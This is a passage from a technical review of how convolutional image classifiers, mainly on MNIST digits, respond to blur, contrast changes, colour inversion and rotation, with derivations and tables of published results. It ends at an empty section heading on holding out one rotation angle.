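Gaussian blur dims thin strokes more than thick ones. When a long straight white line of width v on black is blurred, the brightness at its centre is the share of the blur's weight that falls within the line. This is 2Φ(v/(2s)) − 1, where s is the blur's standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Cheng and Li give their blur a "radius" of 1.2 pixels. If this is the standard deviation, as it is in the imaging library Pillow, a one-pixel line keeps about 32% of its central brightness and a three-pixel line about 79%. The table compares this blur with two weaker settings from *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*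 (2026) and with a motion blur of 5 pixels, the length Basu and colleagues used in 2015.

| Blur | Brightness left in a one-pixel line | In a three-pixel line |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, s = 0.6 | 60% | 99% |
| Gaussian, s = 1.0 | 38% | 87% |
| Gaussian, s = 1.2 | 32% | 79% |
| Motion, 5 pixels, across the line | 20% | 60% |
| Motion, 5 pixels, along the line | 100%, except near the ends | 100%, except near the ends |

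Blur therefore reduces contrast, more so for thin strokes than for thick ones. It also changes apparent thickness, but whether a stroke becomes thicker or thinner depends on how thickness is measured. At s = 1.2, the pixels on either side of a one-pixel line reach 23% brightness, not much less than the centre. The line is then about three pixels wide if measured at half its own peak brightness, but it disappears if only pixels brighter than 50% are counted. A network that fails on blurred digits may be reacting to softer edges, lower contrast or changed thickness, and the blur score alone is not enough to tell which.

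The effect of motion blur depends on its direction. Horizontal blur turns a thin upright 1 into a faint band, while vertical blur only makes it slightly longer. Glass blur moves ink without averaging it, so strokes can stay bright while their edges become ragged. Of the three blurs, glass blur is the best for testing whether a classifier needs smooth outlines.

Mu and Gilmer's simple CNN got 94.01% of the digits right under glass blur and 93.67% under motion blur, both lower than its scores for shot and impulse noise. Mu and Gilmer chose one severity for each alteration and did not match severities across alterations, so these scores do not show that blur is harder than noise in general.

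Basu and colleagues (2015) found that motion blur increased errors even in networks trained on it. The lowest error rate among their conventional networks was 3.50% on blurred digits, compared with 1.86% on clean ones. The extra errors may reflect the limits of these old designs as much as lost information. Error rates on blurred digits were stable across ten network sizes, ranging from 3.50% to 5.64%, unlike the erratic results on noise.

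### Measurements from 2026

Cheng and Li's ordinary ERM network correctly classified 97.64% of the noisy digits and 98.05% of the blurred digits, compared with 98.40% of the clean ones. Its training domains included both noise and blur, so neither shift was new. Noisy photographs are much harder to classify. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with weaker noise (σ = 0.15), and its accuracy was only 77.5% on test images with the same noise.

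Cheng and Li's figures for training domains also need some caution. For MMD, one of the methods they compare, they report 99.96% accuracy on noisy digits and 98.38% on clean digits. The first figure would mean four errors in 10,000 noisy images, fewer than almost any classifier makes on clean MNIST. They may have measured these accuracies on images used in training.

*Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* trains both its baseline and its new method on a mixture in which 12% of the examples have Gaussian noise and another 12% have Gaussian blur. For a network trained this way, a test with s = 1.2 goes only slightly beyond the training blur of 1.0. Readers need to know the training mixture before they treat any noise or blur score as evidence about distribution shift.

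*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Gaussian blur did not significantly affect the networks, so the experimenters dropped it and tested motion blur at a range of severities instead. The Gaussian blur result may not carry over to handwriting, because digits are made up of narrow strokes, whereas a shirt is a large filled shape whose interior hardly changes under a blur of a pixel or two.

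### Spatial frequency

Noise and blur affect an image's high spatial frequencies more than brightness changes and fog do. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad shapes come mostly from low frequencies, meaning waves that repeat over many pixels, while sharp edges and speckles need high frequencies.

Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by exp(−2π²s²f²). At s = 1.2, stripes keep 89% of their contrast if they repeat every 16 pixels, 64% if every 8, 17% if every 4 and less than 0.1% if every 2. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same average strength at every frequency. Most frequencies in a small image are high enough for this blur to remove most of their contrast, so most of the noise is fine detail.

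This is why blurring reduces noise. A blur of s = 1.2 lowers the standard deviation of unclipped noise from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the centre of a three-pixel stroke keeps 79% of its brightness. The same reasoning suggests that a network insensitive to fine detail should withstand both noise, which adds such detail, and blur, which removes it.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on photographs in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They first showed that fine detail can be enough for classification. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only high frequencies reached over 50% accuracy, although people could barely see anything in the pictures.

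They then added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, each with the same total strength, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained with Gaussian noise did much better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the very lowest.

The results on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, are mostly consistent with this. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severities. The last column is for a network with a low-pass filter before it, which removes high frequencies from every training and test image.

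| Test images | Ordinary network | Trained with Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

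The filter and training with noise both discourage the use of fine detail. Both improved accuracy on shot noise, impulse noise, Gaussian blur and glass blur, but reduced it on fog and low contrast, which mainly change low frequencies. On motion blur, the filter improved accuracy but training with noise slightly reduced it. Noise and blur are therefore related, but robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

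Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, add evidence about where in the network the problem arises. During training, they penalised large differences between neighbouring outputs of the first layer, which discourages the erratic responses that noise produces in difference filters. The penalty reduced errors on noisy and blurred ImageNet photographs even though the training images contained neither noise nor blur, but it also raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%.

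### Where the frequency account fails

Frequency does not fully explain these results, because training on noise with the same frequencies as fog did not help with fog. Yin and colleagues measured the average strength of fog at each frequency and generated random "fog noise" to match. Training on this noise reduced accuracy on real fog images from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the harshest, although it made the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves.

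Yin and colleagues suggest that natural images carry most of their information in low frequencies, so a network cannot simply learn to ignore low frequencies as it can high ones. Another, simpler difference is that fog noise matches fog in the average strength of each wave but not in how the waves combine. Fog covers the picture with a pale layer that washes it out, while fog noise adds random light and dark patches unrelated to the picture.

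Saikia and colleagues' results support the second explanation. They trained a network further on images with altered contrast, also a low-frequency change but one that depends on the picture. Its accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness, with no loss on clean images. Training can therefore make a network robust to low-frequency shifts, but frequency alone is not enough to predict which training will do so.

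Yin and colleagues worked with photographs, so their results may not hold for digits. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network depends on vary with the dataset. They calculated how strongly a small change at each frequency would affect the network's training error. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, but those trained on the Street View house numbers were most sensitive to low ones. Adding noise at one frequency at a time confirmed the difference, as the house-number network made most of its errors when the noise had low to medium frequencies.

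MNIST may resemble the house numbers in this respect. Ford and colleagues restricted Gaussian noise to the 100 patterns, mostly broad and stroke-like, that account for most of the variation among MNIST digits. At σ = 0.3, ordinary noise has a typical total size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, while the restricted noise has a size of only 0.3 × √100 = 3. Yet the ordinary network's accuracy was 63.3% under the restricted noise, compared with 96.9% under the much larger ordinary noise. The adversarially trained network scored 47.1% under the restricted noise and 78.2% under ordinary noise. For digits, the shape of the noise can matter far more than its amount, and the independent pixel noise used in most test suites may be one of the easier forms.

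## Contrast change and colour inversion

Contrast changes and inversion both apply the formula x′ = ax + b to every pixel, where x is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. Each new value depends only on the pixel's old value, not on chance, as with noise, or on neighbouring pixels, as with blur, so every stroke keeps its place and outline. Lowering contrast uses a value of a between 0 and 1, while inversion uses a = −1 and b = 1, which gives x′ = 1 − x. Inverted MNIST digits are dark on a white background, so they look more like ordinary handwriting than the originals do.

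### Two formulas for lower contrast

"Contrast reduced by a factor of c" can mean either of two things:

- Scaling towards black: x′ = cx.
- Scaling towards the mean: x′ = m + c(x − m), where m is the average brightness of the image.

The table works out both for c = 0.4 and m = 0.13, roughly the average for MNIST.

| | Original | Scaled towards black | Scaled towards the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
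| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0.078 |
| White ink | 1 | 0.4 | 0.478 |
| Average brightness | 0.13 | 0.052 | 0.13 |
| Gap between ink and background | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both formulas shrink the gap by the same amount, but only the second turns the background grey. The shade varies from image to image, because a 1 contains less ink than a 0 and so has a lower m.

Standard software gives the two formulas different names. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*, the brightness function multiplies every pixel by a factor, scaling it towards black, and the contrast function mixes the image with its mean. Debian's *ImageEnhance.py*, a file from the Python Imaging Library, also uses the mean for contrast. Cheng and Li give a factor of 0.4 for their contrast domain but no formula. If they used a standard contrast function, their digits have a background of about 0.08.

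### Bias terms and dim digits

The constant k in a unit's output w·x + k is called a bias term, and the step that sets negative outputs to zero is a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Suppose that every bias term is 0 and that the image is scaled towards black by a positive factor c. Then

ReLU(w·(cx)) = ReLU(c(w·x)) = c × ReLU(w·x).

The unit's output shrinks by the same factor, c, as the image. The next layer's inputs are then multiplied by c, so its outputs are too, and so on to the final scores. Averaging neighbouring outputs or taking their maximum also preserves the factor. Since all ten final scores are multiplied by c, the highest stays the highest and the network's answer doesn't change.

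Bias terms break this, because they don't shrink with the image:

ReLU(w·(cx) + k) = c × ReLU(w·x + k/c).

Applying this layer by layer shows that dimming the image by a factor c has the same effect on the answer as dividing every bias term by c. At c = 0.4 the bias terms count 2.5 times as much, and at c = 0.01 they count 100 times as much. As c shrinks further, they eventually outweigh the image and the network gives the same answer to every input. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) points out that if the bias terms are small to begin with, the network is almost unaffected until the image is nearly black.

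In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks, one with bias terms and one without, and tested them on images multiplied by smaller and smaller factors. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Network | c = 1 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with bias terms | 88.12 | 87.07 | 79.52 | 65.82 | 16.34 |
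| MNIST, without | 88.27 | 88.27 | 88.27 | 88.27 | 88.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with bias terms | 89.10 | 67.10 | 24.16 | 12.46 | 10.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, without | 89.02 | 89.02 | 89.02 | 89.02 | 89.02 |
| ImageNet, with bias terms | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 21.81 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, without | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 |

The guarantee lowered accuracy by 1.55 points on ImageNet and left it essentially unchanged on the small images. Adding dimmed copies to the training set worked less well. Networks with bias terms then roughly matched those without for factors from 0.25 down to 0.01, but still did poorly at 0.001.

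The MNIST rows come from a weak network, whose 88% accuracy is no better than that of LeCun's 1998 linear classifier. A good CNN might lose accuracy faster or slower. The smallest contrast factors are also unrealistic, because in an ordinary image file only grey levels 0 to 3 remain at c = 0.01, and every pixel rounds to black at c = 0.001. For moderate changes like c = 0.4, the MNIST results suggest a small loss of accuracy.

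Removing bias terms protects only against scaling towards black. Scaling towards the mean also adds (1 − c)m to every pixel, which adds (1 − c)m times the sum of its weights to each first-layer unit. Unless the weights sum to zero, this acts like a new bias term. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) discusses denoising networks that handle both the scaling and the added constant. One older design constrains each filter so that it maps a uniform grey area to itself. The paper's new method leaves the network's internals unchanged and enforces equivariance only between input and output.

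### Standardising each image

A simpler remedy for classifiers is to standardise each image before the network sees it: z = (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that image's pixels. If x becomes ax + b with a positive, the mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation becomes as. Then

z′ = (ax + b − am − b)/(as) = (x − m)/s = z.

Both kinds of contrast change disappear, apart from rounding errors. *Visual Representations* (2014) applies the same idea to small patches, dividing by the average strength of the brightness changes within the patch.

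Many MNIST programs subtract about 0.13 from every pixel and divide by about 0.31. Because they use the same two numbers for all images, a dim digit stays dim, unlike when each image is rescaled separately. This step also moves black from 0 to −0.42, so multiplying the original pixels by c no longer multiplies the network's input by c, and a network without bias terms is no longer guaranteed to predict the same class.

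Standardising doesn't remove inversion. With a = −1, the mean becomes 1 − m, the standard deviation stays the same and z becomes −z. Standardising does remove the large change in overall brightness, from 0.13 to 0.87 for an average MNIST image, so testing inversion on standardised images would show how much of the damage comes from the reversed sign alone.

Moderate contrast changes have caused only small measured losses of accuracy on digits, far smaller than those from inversion. Cheng and Li's ERM network classified 97.77% of the low-contrast digits correctly, against 98.40% of the clean ones, but it had trained on low-contrast digits. Brightening, a related change, lowered the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's simple CNN by less than 2 points.

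### Why a linear classifier fails on inverted digits

A linear classifier gives each digit j a score w_j·x + k_j and answers with the digit that scores highest. On the inverted image, the score is

w_j·(1 − x) + k_j = K_j − w_j·x, where K_j is the sum of the weights in w_j plus k_j.

The evidence for a digit, w_j·x, is now subtracted from its score. If neither k_j nor K_j differed between digits, the ranking would reverse exactly and the correct digit would come last. In practice the constants differ, but for reasons that have little to do with the digit in the image. Some pixels near the border are black in every training image. Their weights are always multiplied by 0, so the training errors do not change them. Inversion turns these pixels white and adds their weights, often still at random starting values, to K_j.

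A linear classifier can recognise at most one of the ten digits in both polarities (light on dark and dark on light), whatever its weights. An image and its negative average to a uniform grey of 0.5, so each digit's score on that grey is the average of its scores on the two images. If 7 scores highest on both an image and its negative, it must also score highest on the grey, and only one digit can do that. The most common digit in the test set, 1, makes up 11.35% of it, so accuracy on the originals plus accuracy on the negatives can't exceed 111.35%. A classifier that gets 88% of the originals right therefore gets at most about 23% of the negatives right.

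Training a linear classifier on both polarities doesn't help either. Every setting of its weights has a mirror setting that gives each image the scores the first gives to its negative. On a training set with both versions of every digit, the two settings have the same loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual loss is convex, so the average of the two settings does at least as well as either. Every pixel weight in that average is zero, so the classifier can't get a lower loss than it would by ignoring the image.

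In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) found that a linear classifier scored 0% on negative images after ordinary training. When they trained it on both original and negative images, it reached only about 15% even on the training images.

Adding layers doesn't necessarily remove the limit on combined accuracy for original and inverted digits. In *Symmetry constrained machine learning*, Bergman (2018) considered networks without bias terms in which reversing the sign of a unit's input reverses the sign of its output. With pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, inversion changes x to −x, so every final score changes sign and the ranking reverses exactly. Accuracy on originals and accuracy on negatives therefore can't add up to more than 100%. On small 8 by 8 digit images, such a network scored 84% on originals and 0.1% on negatives.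 Adding bias terms removes the strict limit, but this alone barely helped, and the scores were 81% and 2%. After training on both polarities, the network with bias terms scored 68% and 69%, while the one without them scored 12% and 9%.

### Convolutional networks on negatives

Convolutional networks with ReLUs are not bound by the strict limit, but most still do badly on negatives. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained LeNet-5 on ordinary MNIST digits. It classified 99.21% of the clean test digits correctly but only 34.65% of the negatives, which it tended to label 4 or 6.

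Hosseini and colleagues then added shifted and reflected copies to the training set. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, at 99.25%, but accuracy on negatives fell to 12.38%. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. They argue that such copies tie the network more closely to light digits on black, since none of them changes the polarity. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether shifting or reflection caused the drop, and reflection is an odd choice for digits because it produces backwards 2s and 3s. The result shows that data augmentation can leave clean accuracy unchanged while making a network much less accurate under another kind of image shift.

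Inversion disrupts the network in several ways at once. A filter that detects edges has weights that sum to about zero, so inversion reverses the sign of its output. Because the ReLU passes only positive values, a filter that responded to the upper edge of a stroke now responds to the lower edge. Filters whose weights have a large positive sum respond all over the white background, producing far more activation than they did in training. Many networks also pad the image with zeros so that filters can work at its edges. This padding blends into the black background of an MNIST digit but forms a sharp black frame around an inverted one.

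Mu and Gilmer's stripe corruption, which inverts only a vertical band down the middle, is much easier than full inversion. Their simple CNN still classified 91.47% of those digits correctly, perhaps because the background on both sides stays black.

People have little trouble with negatives, though the evidence comes from traffic signs. Hosseini and colleagues asked ten people to match German traffic signs to a chart of the possible types, without telling them that some images were negatives. Their accuracy fell from 98.48% to 97.31% for colour images and from 98.00% to 96.41% for grey ones. The accuracy of a CNN trained on the signs fell from 98.54% to 12.66% for colour images and from 98.12% to 12.29% for grey ones. People can almost certainly read dark digits on white too, but this experiment didn't test that.

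Accuracy fell less on inverted photographs. On CIFAR-10, a nine-layer network dropped from 84.01% to 47.88%, and a five-layer one from 78.24% to 38.55%. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller because colours vary within each class: birds and cars come in both light and dark versions, so training already exposes the network to something like inversion.

Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi (2021), in *PowerLinear Activation Functions with application to the first layer of CNNs*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They trained ResNet-18 networks separately on MNIST and on greyscale versions of the Street View house numbers, which include both light digits on dark and dark digits on light. Inversion reduced accuracy from 99.52% to 11.36% on MNIST, but only from 94.51% to 92.92% on the house numbers. The network can clearly learn to read both polarities, but MNIST contains only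 light digits on dark.

### Batch normalisation and the missing tenth digit

In their 2018 study, Hosseini and colleagues built three networks with the same design and the same 99.5% accuracy on clean digits. They trained the first only on ordinary digits, and it scored 28.3% on inverted ones. They trained the second on both ordinary and inverted digits, and it scored 99.5% on the inverted ones. The third also trained on both, but the researchers deliberately mislabelled the inverted digits, labelling an inverted 3 as a 4 and an inverted 4 as a 5, for example. Because of this mislabelling, it scored 0% on inverted digits when tested against their true labels. Accuracy on clean digits therefore does not indicate how well a network classifies inverted ones.

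They next tested whether a network could learn about inversion from some digits and apply it to others. They trained on all the ordinary digits plus the negatives of nine of the ten classes, then tested on negatives of the tenth. Accuracy averaged 97.7% over the ten choices of missing class. The test negatives were made from training images, so the network had seen the same handwriting before inversion, but it had never seen a negative of that digit.

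This worked only with batch normalisation, a step between layers that rescales their outputs. During training, a network processes images in batches. For each filter, batch normalisation calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the outputs across the batch and replaces each output u with

γ(u − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are numbers that the network learns. Once training is over, the network normally uses stored averages of μ and σ. The step then applies the same formula to every image, so it doesn't remove contrast changes as standardising each image does. In fact, Geng and colleagues had to remove or replace batch normalisation to get their guarantee, because μ and β don't shrink when the image gets dimmer.

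| Training images | CNN with batch normalisation | CNN without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits only | 28.3% | 12.2% |
| Ordinary digits and negatives of the nine other classes | 97.7% | 0% |

Without batch normalisation, adding the nine classes of negatives made the result worse. A simple explanation is that, if the missing class is 9, no training image with a white background has the label 9, so a network can use a white background to rule out a 9 without making any training errors. Networks without convolutional filters also scored 0%, even with batch normalisation.

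It is less clear why batch normalisation steers a CNN away from this shortcut. Hosseini and colleagues point to its original purpose of keeping each layer's inputs in a steady range. When a batch contains both polarities, the batch mean μ lies between their typical outputs, so neither polarity dominates the next layer. But batch normalisation also changes how fast and smoothly a network trains, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The result also depends on whether the test used stored averages or recalculated them from a batch of negatives, since recalculating would partly cancel the change in background.

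A network can even learn to recognise inverted digits from inverted images of other symbols. Hosseini and colleagues trained on ordinary MNIST digits and on notMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many fonts, with the letters in both polarities. Accuracy on inverted digits reached 99.8%. With only 10 to 100 inverted letters, however, it fell from 28.3% to 0%, and with 10,000 it reached 99%. The letters had their own labels in this experiment, so a few inverted letters probably taught the network that a white background means a letter. Adding images of random noise and their negatives did not help, and accuracy stayed at about 30%.

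### Filters that work in both polarities

A network can also be designed to cope with inversion without training on inverted images. In *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) added two fixed filters, modelled on cells in the retina, to a CNN. Some of these cells respond to a bright spot with darker surroundings, and others to a dark spot with brighter surroundings. The "on" filter subtracts a weighted average of the surrounding pixels from a weighted average of the central ones, and the "off" filter does the reverse.

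The weights of each filter sum to zero. Away from the edge of the image, it follows that

on(1 − x) = 0 − on(x) = off(x).

Inversion therefore swaps the two responses without losing either. The network sends them along separate paths and combines the results later. Because it learns different weights for the two paths, the swap still changes the input to later layers, so the network's answer may change.

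On inverted digits, the network with both filters scored 93.9%, averaged over six runs, compared with 29.0% for an ordinary CNN. A third network, with only the "on" type of fixed centre-surround filter, scored 35.7%. All three scored about 99% on the original digits. These results suggest that pairing the two filters matters more than fixed edge detection.

Babaiee and colleagues describe MNIST as black digits on white and their inverted test set as white on black, the reverse of the usual description. MNIST files store each pixel as a number, from 0 for background up to 255 for ink, and a program can display either end of the scale as black. Babaiee and colleagues trained on the original values and tested on 255 minus those values, so the comparison holds under either description.

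Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi achieved exact invariance to colour inversion by replacing the ReLU in the first layer with a function that gives t and −t the same output, which is t²/2 for values between −1 and 1 and |t| − 1/2 beyond that. They scaled the pixels to the range −1 to 1, so inversion only reverses the sign of each filter's output, and the new function removes the sign. Their ResNet-18 scored 99.48% on both the original and the inverted digits. However, the first layer of such a network responds identically to light and dark strokes, which could be a drawback in tasks where the difference matters.

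### Later results and their spread

The following table brings together the results for networks that saw no inverted images in training.

| Source | Network | Clean digits | Inverted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2017 | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2017 | LeNet-5, shifted and reflected copies added | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2018 | CNN with batch normalisation | 99.5% | 28.3% |
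| Babaiee and colleagues, 2021 | Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 29.0% |
| Babaiee and colleagues, 2021 | CNN with on and off filters | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi, 2021 | ResNet-18 | 99.52% | 11.36% |
| Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi, 2021 | ResNet-18, symmetric first layer | 99.48% | 99.48% |
| Cheng and Li, 2026 | ERM | 98.40% | 9.79% |
| Cheng and Li, 2026 | Their best method | 96.78% | 85.43% |

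Ordinary networks score from about 10% to 35% on inverted digits, although they all do very well on clean ones. Some of this variation is random. Babaiee and colleagues report a spread of ±10.1 points for their ordinary CNN over six runs, against ±0.2 on the original digits. The training data contains no white backgrounds, so small differences between runs can have large effects on inverted digits.

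The lowest-scoring networks may be giving nearly the same answer to every negative. Always answering 5 would score 8.92%, and always answering 1 would score 11.35%, almost exactly the ResNet-18's result. A count of how often the network gave each answer, like the one in the 2017 study, would show whether this happened.

In Cheng and Li's experiment, the most recent of these tests, all four training domains have light digits on a dark background, so none includes inverted digits. Six established methods for learning from several domains scored between 26.78% and 41.56% on inverted digits. Cheng and Li's own method divides a network's internal description of the image into segments, estimates how much each segment contributes to correct answers, and retrains a classifier on the best few. It scored 83.42% with two segments, 85.43% with three and 80.93% with four. Without repeated runs, the ranking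 of these three versions means little, but the lead of about 40 points over the other methods is probably real. On clean digits, Cheng and Li's method scored between 1 and 2 points lower than ERM.

### Negatives as a test of shape

Hosseini and colleagues proposed accuracy on negative images as a measure of shape bias, the human tendency to sort objects by shape more than by colour or texture. They argue that an inverted digit keeps its shape, so a network that relied on shape would recognise it. By that standard, ordinary CNNs don't rely on shape unless their training encourages it.

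Their own third network is a problem for this argument. It scored 0% on negatives with the true labels, but it gave the altered label 99.5% of the time. It had to recognise the shape of an inverted 3 to answer "4" for nearly every one. It therefore used both shape and polarity, and the 0% score reflects only its use of polarity. An ordinary network may likewise have learned the shapes of light strokes in detail without learning that dark strokes can form the same shapes.

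A high score on inverted digits doesn't prove that a network relies on shape, because the invariance can come from the arithmetic of its inputs or first layer. Bergman trained networks on products of pairs of pixels, which don't change under inversion because (−x)(−y) = xy. With randomly chosen pairs, which contain no direct information about which pixels are neighbours, a network with bias terms scored 82% on both polarities. Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi's symmetric first layer would give equal scores on both polarities even if the network had learned a useless shortcut.

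Accuracy on negatives is best understood as a direct measure of whether a network needs the polarity it was trained on. It is not good evidence of how the network will handle noise or blur. For photographs, even measures that test shape bias more directly don't support that inference. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that models with a stronger preference for shape over texture tended to be less accurate on ordinary test images, and that this preference did not explain how well models coped with corrupted ones.

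## Rotation

Rotation moves a digit's strokes and changes their direction without changing their brightness, unlike inversion, which changes only brightness. The ends of the digit move much further than its middle. A large enough rotation can change which digit a person reads.

### How far the ink moves

Let u be a pixel's distance to the right of the image's centre and v its distance above it. An anticlockwise turn through an angle θ sends (u, v) to

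u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ,
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ.

Rotating an image by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2). Ten pixels from the centre, about where a tall digit ends, a rotation of 20 degrees moves the ink 3.5 pixels, 45 degrees moves it 7.7 and 90 degrees moves it 14.1. At that distance, a stroke about three pixels wide may no longer overlap its old position after a 20-degree rotation. Two pixels from the centre, a 20-degree rotation moves the ink only 0.7 pixels.

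Programs apply the rotation formula backwards. For each pixel of the new image, they calculate which point of the old image it came from. That point usually lies between four pixels, and bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them. If the point is 0.4 of the way from one column to the next and 0.4 of the way from one row to the next, the four weights are 36%, 24%, 24% and 16%. Quarter turns need no interpolation, because every pixel lands exactly on another pixel's position.

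Rotating an image can leave its corners empty, and the program has to fill them. Black fill blends into the background of an MNIST digit but leaves visible triangles on a photograph. *GC-LIF* (Luu, Luu and Thang, 2026) avoids this in its tests at multiples of 45 degrees by keeping only a central disc of each image and filling the rest with the dataset's average value. It treats the unrotated images the same way, so the fill doesn't indicate whether an image was rotated.

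### Why a filter copes with a shift but not a turn

When a digit moves within the image, a convolutional filter's responses move with it, but when the digit rotates, the responses do not, in general, simply rotate with it. Applying a filter w to a rotated image gives the same result as turning w back by the same angle, applying it to the original image, and rotating the output. The network has never used the turned filter's responses unless it happens to have learned that filter.

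An edge filter still responds strongly after a small rotation. A simple difference filter responds to a straight edge in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the edge and the filter's preferred direction. If the edge starts in that direction, the response keeps 94% of its strength after a turn of 20 degrees and 71% after 45, but none after 90. Rotation also moves the ink, which affects later layers because they combine edges in particular places.

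The filters' advantage on shifted digits doesn't always extend to the whole network. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) attribute this to the steps that shrink the image between layers. If such a step keeps the larger value of each pair of pixels, the row 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1. When the row is shifted one pixel to the right, it is 0, 0, 1, 1 and becomes 0, 1. Many networks also end with separate weights for each position, so a shifted response is multiplied by weights trained for a different position.

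The simple CNN tested by Mu and Gilmer got 93.73% of the rotated digits in MNIST-C right but only 56.33% of the shifted ones, which seems to contradict the theory. Part of the reason is that the two tests aren't equally severe. A turn about the centre leaves the inner part of the digit almost in place, while a shift moves all of it.

### When a turned digit becomes another digit

A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a 6 rotated by α degrees looks like a 9 rotated by α − 180 degrees. At 90 degrees, a reader cannot tell a 6 lying on one side from a 9 lying on the other. If the angles in a test span less than 180 degrees, a rotated 6 need not look like any rotated 9 in that test.

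The digits 1 and 7 can become confusable at much smaller angles. Some people write a 1 with a long upstroke before the vertical. If that upstroke rises at 30 degrees, turning the digit clockwise by 30 degrees makes the upstroke horizontal and tilts the vertical down to the left, which is the shape of a 7. A 7 turned counterclockwise can become such a 1. How often this happens depends on the writers' handwriting.

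Researchers have used different ranges of rotation. Cheng and Li rotate digits by 20 degrees. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) trains on rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, which it describes as imitating the slight variation in natural images. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) tests MNIST at up to 60 degrees either way. For a test that scores all ten digits against their original labels, about 30 degrees either way is a defensible limit, with a check of the 1s and 7s near that limit. Between 30 and 90 degrees, the labels need closer inspection. Beyond 90 degrees, a test should leave out 6 and 9 or count either answer as correct.

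Networks trained for tests that rotate digits over the full circle score above 98%, even though an upside-down 6 can look like a 9. The MNIST test set has 958 sixes and 1,009 nines. If rotated 6s and 9s were indistinguishable, a network could do no better than label them all 9, which would limit its accuracy to about 90.4%. The networks must therefore use differences in how people write the two digits, such as a straighter stem on the 9. A person who reads an upside-down 6 as a 9 would be marked wrong on such a test, but that error has little to do with robustness.

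### Three tests called "rotated MNIST"

| Training digits | Test digits | Is the test angle new? |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Rotated | Yes |
| Random angles over the full circle (MNIST-rot) | Random angles over the full circle | No |
| Five of the six angles 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees | The sixth angle | Yes, but it is 15 degrees from the nearest training angle |

The rotation part of MNIST-C belongs to the first type. All six models that Mu and Gilmer tested scored between 91.45% and 93.73% on it, whereas their scores on brightness ranged much more widely, from 10.36% to 98.08%. Further training on rotated digits raised the simple CNN's score to 99.13%, so the rotated images still contained almost all the information needed to recognise the digits.

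Larger rotations lower accuracy far more. Luu and colleagues trained an ordinary CNN on upright digits and tested it on every test digit in all four quarter-turn positions. It scored 99.20% on the upright digits but averaged 43.17% over the four positions, which implies about 24% on the other three. Some of the errors are upside-down 6s and 9s that a person would also misread.

MNIST-rot, the second type, comes from the 2007 datasets by Larochelle and colleagues and involves no distribution shift. Its reported size varies, so it needs checking in each paper. *REViT* (2026) reports 62,000 images, while Singh and colleagues describe 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. With 2,000 test images, an accuracy of 98% has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6 percentage points.

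### Holding out one angle

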